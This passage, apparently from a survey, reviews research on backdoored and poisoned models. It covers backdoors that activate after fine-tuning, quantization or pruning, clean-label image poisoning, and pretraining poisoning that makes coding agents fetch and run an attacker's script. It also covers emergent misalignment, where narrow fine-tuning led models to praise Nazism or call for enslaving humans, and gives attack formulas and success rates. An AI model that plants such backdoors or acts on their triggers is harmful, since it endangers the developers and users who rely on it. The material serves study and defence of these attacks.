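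An attacker can add an ordinary trigger to make the behavior harder to catch by testing the model after fine-tuning. In another version, the smaller Llama model advertised only if it had been fine-tuned and the question contained a certain keyword. After fine-tuning on programming data, it advertised in 68.1% of its answers to questions with the keyword and 0.1% of its answers to questions without it. All of these models had 3 billion weights or fewer, because each step of the attacker's training includes an entire simulated fine-tuning run. Nobody knows how well the method would work on much larger models.

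### Poison-then-Hide: image encoders

Image encoders present a different difficulty because the developer often moves them to a task with new classes and very different pictures. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage attack for this case.

In the first stage, the attacker designs the trigger, a faint pattern added to the whole image. To find it, they fine-tune several copies of a clean encoder on images like those the developer will use, then search for a pattern that makes every copy choose the target class but does not affect the original encoder.

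In the second stage, the attacker plants the backdoor by training the encoder on the expected task. The training data includes ordinary images with correct labels and some images that contain the trigger and are labelled as the target class. Two further loss terms keep the encoder close to the original, so that it still recognises everyday objects.

The third stage hides the backdoor. For each image with the trigger, the attacker adds the penalty

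$$\max\Big(0,\; m + z_{t} - \max_{k \neq t} z_k\Big),$$

where z_t is the model's score for the target class, z_k is its score for another class k, and m is a safety margin. If the target class scores 5, the best of the others scores 4 and m is 1, the penalty is 2. It reaches zero only when some other class leads the target by at least m. This training suppresses the model's response to the trigger but, as the results show, leaves something behind that ordinary fine-tuning can restore.

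The main test began with ResNet50, a widely used network pretrained on ImageNet. The developer fine-tuned all of it to sort satellite images into 45 classes, and the attacker wanted the model to classify images with the trigger as "parking lot". Jin and colleagues ran four earlier attacks in the same setting.

| Attack | ASR at release | ASR after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Poison-then-Hide | 0.01% | 87.05% |
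| FAB | 97.25% | 22.40% |
| Hibernated backdoor | 6.96% | 12.30% |
| NeuBA | 97.81% | 7.46% |
| Latent backdoor | 1.27% | 2.26% |

These rates include images that already showed parking lots, so a model with no backdoor would score about 2%. The latent backdoor therefore had practically no effect after fine-tuning. NeuBA's figures include any wrong answer, because the attack doesn't target a class chosen in advance.

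The comparison is less fair to FAB, which Gloaguen and colleagues designed for language models. They kept the unwanted behaviour at 0.3% before fine-tuning, whereas in Jin and colleagues' image version it was almost fully active at release, so that version may not show the best the method can do on images. The 0.01% for Poison-then-Hide also needs caution, because the released model classified only 2.09% of satellite images correctly, about the same as guessing. It was not yet a working satellite classifier in which a tester could have looked for the backdoor.

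On other tasks the advantage mostly disappeared. With photographs of house numbers, Poison-then-Hide reached 54.10%, against 53.81% for the hibernated backdoor and 52.33% for FAB. On microscope slides of tissue, all three reached about 97% with ResNet50. The slides have only two classes, and the Poison-then-Hide model already chose the target class for 57.63% of images with the trigger at release.

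Jin and colleagues say they haven't established why fine-tuning revives the backdoor. They found that encoders that learned the satellite task better in the second stage tended to have a higher final attack success rate (ASR), which suggests that the backdoor shares features with the task and that fine-tuning strengthens both. But learning the task isn't enough, as the encoder with the hibernated backdoor classified 68.12% of satellite images correctly before release and still had a final ASR of only 12.30%. The choice of trigger also mattered, since three other patterns worked well just after planting but largely lost their effect during fine-tuning. Most of the general detection and repair methods the researchers tried failed, but a tool made for CLIP encoders found and repaired the backdoor.

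### What the attacker must foresee

An attacker using Poison-then-Hide must predict the kind of task, a class that the developer's model will include, and roughly what the images will look like. To attack a pneumonia detector, for instance, they could use chest X-rays from a public source instead of the developer's own images. When the attacker prepared with one collection of satellite images and the developer used another, the attack still changed between 39.74% and 87.46% of the model's answers, depending on the encoder. No earlier attack exceeded 17.93%. These percentages exclude images that belonged to the target class or that the model had already assigned to it.

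The attacker also needs far less data than the developer. The attack success rate was 55.29% when the attacker had 3,000 photographs of house numbers and the developer had about 600,000.

The attack can fail even when the attacker correctly predicts the developer's classes. In one test, the attacker prepared the attack with photographs of house numbers and the developer fine-tuned on handwritten digits, which have the same ten classes. The finished model classified 99.39% of the handwritten digits correctly, but the trigger changed only 0.04% of the answers it could have changed, compared with 45.22% when the developer also used house numbers. The trigger had evidently become tied to how the photographs looked, not just to a particular digit.

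The attack also weakens when the developer's images are too similar to the attacker's. When the developer's data included clean, correctly labelled copies of every image the attacker had poisoned, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 99.65% to zero. With copies of a quarter of them, it averaged 46.66% but varied enormously from run to run. An attacker who prepares with a popular public dataset therefore takes a risk, because the developer may train on the same one.

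An attacker using FAB needs to know less about the developer's data in advance, because FAB's simulation of fine-tuning used one general dataset for every target. The attack depends more on the developer's training settings, and on the developer's data not teaching the opposite of the planted behaviour.

### Models that misbehave once compressed

Compression can also activate hidden behaviour, and its effects are easier to predict than those of fine-tuning because the common methods are public and many need no data from the user. One method, quantization, rounds each weight to one of a few allowed values to save memory. If the allowed values were whole numbers, 1.6 and 2.4 would both become 2. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that relies on this rounding. The attacker first trains a harmful model and works out how far each weight can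 move without rounding differently. The attacker then trains the harmful behaviour away while keeping every weight within its range. The released model behaves well, but quantizing it is certain to produce the same harmful model as quantizing the original.

One programming model wrote secure code 82.6% of the time at full precision, compared with 70.5% for the original model. After compression, it wrote secure code 2.8% of the time. In another test, the share of answers containing advertising rose from 0.13% to 74.7%.

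That method needs exact ranges. An attacker can't calculate them for GGUF, a family of formats popular for running models on personal computers, because the rounding of each weight depends on many others. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Egashira, Staab and colleagues found that estimated ranges were good enough. They attacked nine GGUF formats and reported a gap of 88.7 percentage points in the rate of insecure code between the full-precision and compressed models. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (January 2026) describes a newer way to plant the behaviour and then remove it from only the full-precision model.

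Pruning, which deletes a model's least important weights, can also activate hidden harmful behaviour. In *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025), Egashira, Staab and colleagues put the harmful behaviour into weights that pruning would probably keep, and cancelled it with a small number that pruning would probably delete. When the user pruned the model, the cancelling weights disappeared, and the model inserted the attacker's chosen word in up to 99.5% of its answers.

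## Can poisoned training data carry an attack from one task to another?

Poisoned data can carry an attack into a new task even if the attacker never touches a model's weights. The attacker can add a few altered images to a developer's small dataset and rely on the public encoder to make them harmful. The attacker can also put poisoned pages on the web, where a laboratory may collect them for pretraining and pass the attack on to everyone who fine-tunes its model. Poisoning the small dataset has worked very well when the attacker knows the encoder, but much less reliably otherwise. Poisoning pretraining data takes far fewer documents than researchers once assumed, but only some of the planted behaviours have survived later training.

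### Feature collision

Suppose a developer collects pictures from the web and trains a new last layer on a frozen public encoder to tell frogs from airplanes. An attacker wants the finished model to label one particular photograph of an airplane, the target, as a frog. They slightly alter an ordinary picture of a frog, the base image, so that the encoder gives it almost the same representation as the target. The altered picture still looks like a frog, so anyone who labels it will correctly call it one.

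Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, call this a feature collision. The attacker looks for the image

$$p = \arg\min_{x}\; \lVert f(x) - f(t)\rVert_2^2 + \beta\,\lVert x - b\rVert_2^2,$$

where f is the encoder, t is the target and b is the base image. The first term pulls the representation towards the target's, the second keeps the picture looking like the base image, and β sets the balance between them. Wang, Yao and colleagues used a similar calculation in 2018 to alter the image an attacker submits. Here the altered image goes into the training set, and the model later misclassifies an image that nobody has altered. This suits an attacker who can't control the input, such as a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's emails.

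For example, suppose the encoder describes each picture with two numbers, u and v, and the developer's classifier is the straight line that leaves the widest gap between the classes. The training set has frogs at (0, 0) and (0, 4) and an airplane at (4, 0). The line is then u = 2, and the target, at (3.2, 4), falls on the airplane side. Now the attacker adds a frog whose representation is (3, 4). The line becomes 4u − 3v = 8, which is rotated about 37 degrees from the old one, and the model classifies a picture as an airplane if 4u − 3v is greater than 8. The target's value is 12.8 − 12 = 0.8, so the model classifies it as a frog. The training airplane's value is 16, so the model still classifies it correctly.

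Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on a classifier of dogs and fish, built on a frozen InceptionV3 with 900 training images per class. They ran it 1,099 times, each with a different target and a single poisoned image, and it always succeeded. The boundary turned by 23 degrees on average, while accuracy on other images fell by 0.2 points from 99.5%. But the test favoured the attacker, because the last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 images to fit, so training could fit every image, including the poisoned one. With many more images per weight, the developer's classifier might misclassify the poisoned image and leave the boundary where it was.

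When the developer trained every layer, one poisoned image was not enough. Training changed the early layers so that the poisoned frog's representation moved back among the other frogs, while the target airplane's stayed among the airplanes. To prevent this separation, the researchers used 50 different base images and blended a faint copy of the target into each. This made the model misclassify a target bird as a dog about 60% of the time. In a test with airplanes and frogs, the attack succeeded for 53% of random targets and for 70% of the airplanes that the model had classified with the least confidence.

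### Surrounding the target

Feature collision requires the attacker to know the encoder, because two images that share a representation in one encoder may be far apart in another. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, therefore surround the target with several poisoned images instead of placing one on top of it. Their attack, Convex Polytope, looks for poisoned images whose representations h₁, …, h_k satisfy

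$$h_t = \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j h_j, \qquad c_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j = 1,$$

where h_t is the target's representation. In other words, the target is a weighted average of the poisoned images.

If the developer's last layer labels all the poisoned images as ships, it must label the target as a ship too. The layer gives each class i a score s_i(h) that is linear in the representation, so the lead of "ship" over any other class at the target is

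$$s_{ship}(h_t) - s_i(h_t) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j\,\big(s_{ship}(h_j) - s_i(h_j)\big).$$

Every bracket on the right is positive, so the sum is too. If the target lies halfway between two poisoned images on which "ship" leads by 1 and by 3, "ship" leads by 2 at the target. No poisoned image has to be close to the target, so the attack is more likely to work when the real encoder differs from the attacker's.

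Zhu and colleagues trained 18 substitute networks of six designs, then altered five pictures of ships, 1% of the developer's 500 images, so that their features surrounded those of a chosen frog picture in every substitute. With the encoder frozen, this attack, Convex Polytope, succeeded about half the time or more against most of the eight encoders tested. Two of the eight had designs that the attacker hadn't used. Feature collision never succeeded more than 50% of the time. When the developer trained every layer, Convex Polytope almost always failed until the researchers surrounded the target at several layers at once. It then succeeded more than 60% of the time against encoders whose designs were among the substitutes.

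Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Bullseye Polytope* that Convex Polytope's objective is already met once the target is just inside the surrounded region, so the target tends to end up near the edge, where a slightly different encoder may put it outside. Their attack fixes every weight c_j at 1/k, which pulls the target towards the centre. Fixing the weights also removes the slowest part of the calculation, cutting the time for one target from 1,002 minutes to 47. A slower version that averages over more variants of the substitute networks beat Convex Polytope by about 7 percentage points with a frozen encoder and by 27 points when the developer trained every layer.

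The same idea helps when the attacker can't predict the exact photograph. Aghakhani and colleagues put the average representation of five views of a car at the centre and tested the model on angles they hadn't used. The attack succeeded 49.56% of the time, over 16 percentage points more than with a single view, and still needed only five poisoned images. But in most of these tests the substitutes had learned from the same pictures as the developer's encoder. When the two sets of pictures didn't overlap, both attacks succeeded only 20% to 25% of the time.

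### How much the test setting matters

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, argue that the published success rates depend heavily on test conditions. They reproduced the original experiments, then changed one condition at a time, with 100 trials for each.

| Condition | Feature collision | Convex Polytope |
|---|---|---|
| As in the original tests | 92% | 88% |
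| Smaller alterations to the poisoned images | 7% | 80% |
| ResNet-18, a more widely used network, as the encoder | 4% | 88% (already used) |
| Target image mirrored | 7% | 40% |
| Encoder of a design the attacker didn't prepare for | 4% | 16% |
| ResNet-18 pretrained on a different dataset from the developer's | 16% | 100% |

The two columns start from different set-ups, so results can be compared only within each column. Mirroring the target changes it less than photographing the same object on another day would, so these attacks look weak in the physical world. Common training practices, such as randomly cropping and flipping the images, also reduced the success rates of feature collision to 51% and Convex Polytope to below 20%.

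The last row corrects a flaw in the original tests, which used the same image dataset for pretraining and fine-tuning. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that real transfer learning may be less vulnerable, but their results for these two attacks only weakly support this. Convex Polytope did better on the new task, and feature collision had already fallen to 4% with ResNet-18 on the old one.

They also ran the attacks under the same conditions, with 25 poisoned images among 2,500. Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85% of the time against an encoder the attacker knew and 8.5% against two the attacker didn't know. These results understate what a prepared attacker could do, because Bullseye Polytope relies on having many networks to practise on and the attacker was allowed only one. With several networks and 250 poisoned images, even feature collision reached 69% against unknown encoders. An attacker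 might struggle to place that many images, though. When the researchers searched the web for pictures of ten kinds of object, no single site supplied more than 14 of the first 100 results.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that the percentage of poisoned data is a poor measure of an attacker's strength. With 1% of the data poisoned, Convex Polytope's success rate fell from 100% on a dataset of 500 images to 26% on one of 50,000, while feature collision's rose from 46% to 78%. Whether poisoned examples are measured by number or percentage matters even more in pretraining, where a small percentage can mean millions of documents.

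### Poisoned captions

An attacker who poisons pretraining data has no control over the later task and may not know what it will be. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, studied models like CLIP, which learn from captioned pictures by giving each picture a representation close to its caption's. The attacker pairs the target picture with various captions that describe something else, such as a basketball. The captions have to vary because training could fit a single false caption by changing the caption's representation instead of the picture's. Changing the picture's representation is easier when it has to match many captions.

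With three poisoned pairs among 3 million, the model gave the chosen picture the attacker's label, one of 1,000 possible labels, 40% of the time. With 15 among 15 million, the rate was 20%. A backdoor triggered by a small patch on any picture took more poisoned pairs, succeeding 50% of the time with 300, or 0.01% of the data.

These rates are for a model that picks the best-matching description, without further training. Carlini and Terzis also trained a new classifier on the frozen encoder. The attack on a single picture carried over to the classifier whenever it had worked before, but the backdoor sometimes failed to carry over. They did not fine-tune the encoder, so the results don't show how much of either attack would survive fine-tuning.

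They also found an early sign that the number of poisoned examples matters more than the percentage. With 300 poisoned pairs, the backdoor was about equally strong whether the dataset had 50,000 pairs or 3 million. With 75 pairs, it weakened once the dataset reached 2 million.

### Poisoned text and later safety training

After pretraining a language model, a laboratory usually trains it to imitate good answers and then to prefer better answers to worse ones. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data survive both later stages. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% came from the attacker. The poisoned documents imitated conversations between a user and an assistant, in formats different from the one the finished chatbot would use.

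The researchers tried four attacks. Three used a trigger meant to make the model write gibberish, repeat its private instructions or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and taught the model a false fact or a preference for one product over another. All except the harmful-request attack had a measurable effect after the later training. The gibberish attack was by far the strongest. It produced gibberish in up to 100% of answers to prompts with the trigger, and it persisted even when the attacker supplied only 0.001% of the data.

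For harmful requests, the trigger often made the model incoherent but didn't reliably make it less safe. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models weren't capable enough to learn such a complex pattern, since they had received only about 5% of a full pretraining run. Safety training may also have counteracted this attack, because it directly teaches a model to refuse harmful requests but doesn't teach it how to respond to a trigger for gibberish.

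### The number of poisoned documents

A fixed percentage of the training data becomes a huge amount of text as training sets grow. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor. At the length of the documents they used, 260 million tokens would be about 155,000 documents.

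Researchers pretrained 72 models of four sizes (600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights), placing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the training data. The documents were meant to make the model write gibberish when it saw a trigger. Half of the models received about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest of these saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The other half, all of the two smaller sizes, received half or double that many tokens per weight. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

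A likely reason is that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which offsets the extra clean text. The result also held outside pretraining and for attacks that didn't produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again predicted success much better than their percentage of the data. The same was true when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. Harmful compliance can therefore be planted during fine-tuning, although it hadn't survived from pretraining in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

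The finding is limited because the researchers' pretraining experiments tested only gibberish and the change of language, which are easy to learn and don't require a capable model. They also didn't put those models through the later training that produces a chatbot. When they continued pretraining the German-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison.

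### Statements and demonstrations

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a much more dangerous behaviour through the full sequence of training. They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. They then turned each model into an agent that types commands on a computer, using only clean data for imitation, preference training and reinforcement learning. The attacker wanted the agent to download and run a script from the attacker's website. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time, so the same planted behaviour could serve many purposes.

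The researchers compared two kinds of poisoned document. A demonstration is an invented conversation in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the malicious command. A declaration is ordinary prose, such as a technical note, that states as fact that the trigger calls for the command. Declarations worked at least as well as demonstrations for every model size and trigger, and usually much better. Hu and colleagues argue that this is because clean training teaches an agent how to use its tools but doesn't correct false information about when to use them. An attacker using declarations also doesn't have to guess the format of the agent's conversations, and a filter that looks for suspicious chat transcripts would miss the declarations.

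They also compared two triggers. One was a string of rare symbols that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the name of a targeted company, which might appear in an employee's own request. The table gives the results for declarations after all the training, with 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned.

| Model | File path with the company's name | Rare symbols |
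|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7B | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4B | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures are higher than single-attempt success rates would be, because the researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any of them contained the malicious command. If each attempt independently had an 8% chance of success, about 93% of prompts would produce at least one. Still, as with Zhan and colleagues' coding agents, one success might be enough for the attacker.

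The backdoor had little effect right after pretraining, before the model had learned the format of an agent's conversations. It began to work once the model was trained to imitate an agent, and later training barely changed its success rate. For the 4B model and the file-path trigger, the attack succeeded 92.0% of the time after imitation training, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on ordinary tests and almost never produced the command without the trigger.

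The file paths worked much better than the rare symbols, which is surprising because rare triggers had lasted longest in earlier attacks on models such as BERT. Perhaps a statement about what to do in a certain folder resembles the facts a model normally learns from technical documents, whereas a string of symbols has no meaning to connect with an action. Placing the rare symbols differently in the prompt made little difference, so their position probably doesn't explain the gap.

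Hu and colleagues also report that the attack on the largest model still had some success when they reduced the poison to 0.0005% of the data. That is about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. However, Hu and colleagues did only one training run for each lower-rate result, and they trained all their models on the same amount of clean text. Their experiments therefore can't show whether a fixed number of documents would be enough to plant this behaviour in a much larger model trained on far more data.

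## Can training a language model on one subject make it harmful in others?

Yes, training a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can make it give harmful answers on subjects the examples never mention. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The poisoned documents in the previous section demonstrated or described the behaviour the attacker wanted, whereas much of the harmful behaviour here does not appear in the training data. How often emergent misalignment occurs varies greatly with the model, the data and how researchers measure it.

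### The insecure code experiment

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) is the journal version of a study first released in February 2025. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer whose code had a security flaw. Neither the request nor the answer mentioned the flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding requests. It also responded to harmless questions unrelated to code by claiming that AI should enslave humans, praising Nazi ideology and giving illegal or violent advice.

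The researchers measured this with eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values and again for coherence. Most studies classify an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for agreement and above 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect. However, the researchers had selected those eight questions. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that GPT-4o's rate was 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance.

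Two control datasets helped to narrow down the cause. One had secure code. The other had the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it to be insecure, for example to teach a class. Training on either dataset did not produce similar behaviour, so Betley and colleagues suggested that the model responds to the intent the examples imply. Giving someone flawed code without a warning seems malicious unless they asked for it.

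The teaching control has held up less well than the secure one. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions, but 7.1% when the questions were framed as class material. GPT-4o reached only 0.3%. In Nadaf's tests of a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, the teaching version led to slightly more misaligned answers than the original (4.5% to 8.0%, against 1.8% to 5.2%). Giving an innocent reason for the bad examples may help, but developers can't rely on it.

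### How an attacker could use the effect

An attacker could offer a developer a narrow dataset, or upload one to a company that sells fine-tuning as a service. A developer who wanted a programming assistant might test only its programming. A company that screened the data for hate speech or violent advice would find none. The attacker has little control over the result, because the harmful answers are scattered across subjects and nobody chose their content. The attack is therefore better suited to discrediting a product than to making a face recognition system admit a particular stranger.

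A trigger, such as a specific word, gives the attacker more control. Betley and colleagues also produced models that were misaligned only when the user's message contained a trigger. Something similar can happen without a deliberate trigger when bad data is mixed with good. Earlier work had suggested that at least 75% of the code examples must be insecure to cause emergent misalignment. If so, someone who supplies only a small part of a dataset could not carry out the attack.

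Dubiński and colleagues showed that this threshold is misleading. They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and asked the eight questions with and without an instruction to put the answer in a code template like those in the training data. Without the instruction, GPT-4o's misalignment stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the data was insecure code. With it, misalignment was 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1 when only 20% of the data was insecure code.

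The cue can also be a topic. In another test, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. An attacker who knew what was in the data could use such a cue, though at that rate it would usually take several attempts to get a misaligned answer.

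Harmless training examples can also make a model harmful. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, together with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions all asked for an unusual answer format. The model took on Hitler's persona when a user asked for that format and otherwise behaved normally. When Dubiński and colleagues trained models on the same data, the models called themselves Hitler 31% of the time in that format and gave misaligned answers to 11% of the general questions.

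Betley, Cocola and colleagues describe an "inductive backdoor", in which neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour appears in the training data. The model infers both from what it already knows. They trained a model on the benevolent goals of the good Terminator in *Terminator 2*. When told that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, the model adopted the goals of that film's murderous Terminator. Inspecting the training data would not have revealed the trigger or the harmful behaviour. However, the attacker needs a story that has a suitable villain and that the model learned in pretraining.

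### Why a narrow lesson might spread

The leading explanation is that models contain an internal direction for misbehaviour in general, and that narrow training pushes them along it. A representation can be treated as a point in space. Researchers estimate the direction v by averaging a model's representations h over misaligned answers and subtracting the average over aligned ones:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{misaligned}} - \bar h_{\text{aligned}}.$$

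To test whether v matters, they remove it from each representation while the model runs:

$$h' = h - \frac{h\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\, v.$$

For example, if h is (3, 4) and v is (0, 1), removing the component of h along v leaves (3, 0). If this removal makes misaligned answers rarer, the direction v contributes to them.

This would also explain why the model doesn't confine its bad behaviour to one subject. If the training data contains only bad medical advice, a model can fit it by giving bad advice about medicine alone or about everything. The data has no examples from other subjects that would penalise the general solution. The narrow solution requires the model to recognise medical questions and limit the change to them. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) report in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* that Soligo and colleagues found the general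 solution needs smaller changes to the weights and is more stable.

Nadaf looked for such a structure in a model before any harmful fine-tuning. He had the model read the same answers twice, once after text describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after text describing the same speaker as cautious. In each of four subjects, the differences between the two readings formed a small group of directions. The overlap between different subjects' directions averaged 0.513, where 1 means identical and chance would give 0.0008.

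He then blocked these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad data. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions changed nothing. When he added the directions to the original model, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned. This is strong evidence that the directions can cause misalignment, but weaker evidence about why misalignment spreads, because blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour that could have spread. He ran all of the tests on one model.

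In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute that the same direction underlies misalignment from all training data. In an Olmo model with 32 billion weights, the directions produced by bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%. Removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised its misalignment to 15.28%, whereas removing a shared direction should have lowered it.

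The researchers' own explanation is that misalignment spreads to prompts that the original model represents much like the training data. They measured how far 822 prompts lay from the average training prompt, then fine-tuned the model and scored its answers. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance grew. Before fine-tuning, there was almost no correlation. The −0.73 figure somewhat overstates the support for their explanation, because the researchers averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the result from the best layer. For the advice datasets, the nearest prompts were also the most open-ended, and open-ended prompts leave more room for a harmful answer.

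The two sets of results may be compatible. Nadaf found directions by contrasting descriptions of a speaker in an untouched model, while Li and colleagues found theirs in models after training. A model could have a general representation of a reckless speaker, and training on code could also change the model in ways that training on advice does not.

### What remains after closer checks

Some of the reported misalignment comes from how it is measured. When Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored the same answers with different judge models and slightly different threshold rules, the misaligned share ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights on odd but harmless data. After training on unpopular aesthetic tastes, 5.88% of the model's coherent answers were misaligned, and after training on answers about excrement, 4.52% were. A rate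 of a few per cent may therefore reflect unusual training data in general rather than malicious content.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on chemistry questions from a public forum, paired with either the most upvoted or the most downvoted human replies. Even the upvoted replies caused broad misalignment, though less than the downvoted ones. Because people wrote the replies, this result also shows that the effect doesn't depend on data written by other AI models.

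Surface features of the training data also affect misalignment. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice while keeping the content, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. It fell in both directions, so the code format alone can't explain the drop. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the model resisted the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the lengths were matched, the model became misaligned again in the second round. Length therefore explained the apparent immunity, while the original misalignment remained. Rao and colleagues also found no change in the adapter's weights that reliably coincided with the change in behaviour.

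The most thorough check so far is a benchmark called EMERGE. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. They left out test questions from the training subject. For 12 of the datasets they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. If r is how often a model shows a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ how often it does afterwards, the score is

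$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r},$$

the share of the possible increase that occurred. A rise from 60% to 80% therefore scores 0.5, and a rise from zero to 20% scores only 0.2. This matters for deception, which the models already showed 46% to 70% of the time before fine-tuning.

The controls stayed near zero, so the prompts and fine-tuning alone were not enough to cause the effect. Because the controls gave good answers, they don't test whether training on strange but harmless answers would have the same effect. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may have come from reduced ability. Llama-3.3-70B's result is more convincing, because it scored 0.306 and lost only 1.7 points. Qwen's low score may be due to its unusual design, since the adapters left much of the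 network unchanged.

Larger models were not consistently more susceptible, and the two newest models were the least susceptible. Training on the insecure code that started this research had little effect. Averaged over the eight models, it produced no misaligned answers to the original eight questions, although the score for discrimination rose by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates of misaligned answers to those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, so the rate alone does not show how a model misbehaves. Each combination had only one training run, at a tenth of the learning rate Kaczér and colleagues used. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment generally grows as a model fits its training data more closely, so heavier training might have produced higher scores.

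### Losing refusals after harmless training

Fine-tuning can also make a model more willing to carry out harmful requests. This is a different problem, although the same training run can cause both. Betley and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code usually kept refusing openly harmful requests while giving harmful answers to innocent ones. Models fine-tuned to stop refusing complied with harmful requests but didn't show the same broad misalignment.

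Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that training a model on popular instruction datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly can weaken its refusals, even when nobody intends it. In later tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, an untampered Llama model also became more compliant after fine-tuning on mathematics.

Most of the harm seems to come from a small part of the data. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by He and colleagues, who selected 100 harmless examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful answers. Fine-tuning on them raised the success rate of harmful requests to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. The selected examples were disproportionately lists and mathematics questions. An attacker could use this method to choose training data that would pass a content filter.

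A developer can use the same method to remove such data. Reddy and colleagues compared the gradients of all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, with those of unsafe answers, and removed the 20% that matched most closely. Models trained on the rest were up to 22% less vulnerable to an automated method of getting around refusals, and kept most of their abilities.

Comparing gradients also linked insecure code to emergent misalignment. In a Mistral model already misaligned by training on insecure code, the gradient of an insecure example was closer than that of a secure example to the gradients of the model's harmful answers 86.5% of the time. In a Qwen model the figure was 60.4%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Because the comparison used harmful answers from the misaligned models themselves, it is better suited to tracing a known problem than to screening new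 data.

### Countermeasures during and after training

Kaczér and colleagues tested several ways to prevent emergent misalignment during fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers that a Qwen model with 7 billion weights gave to general questions after training on bad examples from each of four subjects.

| Countermeasure | Medical | Legal | Security | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
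| None | 19.75 | 25.29 | 26.25 | 4.01 |
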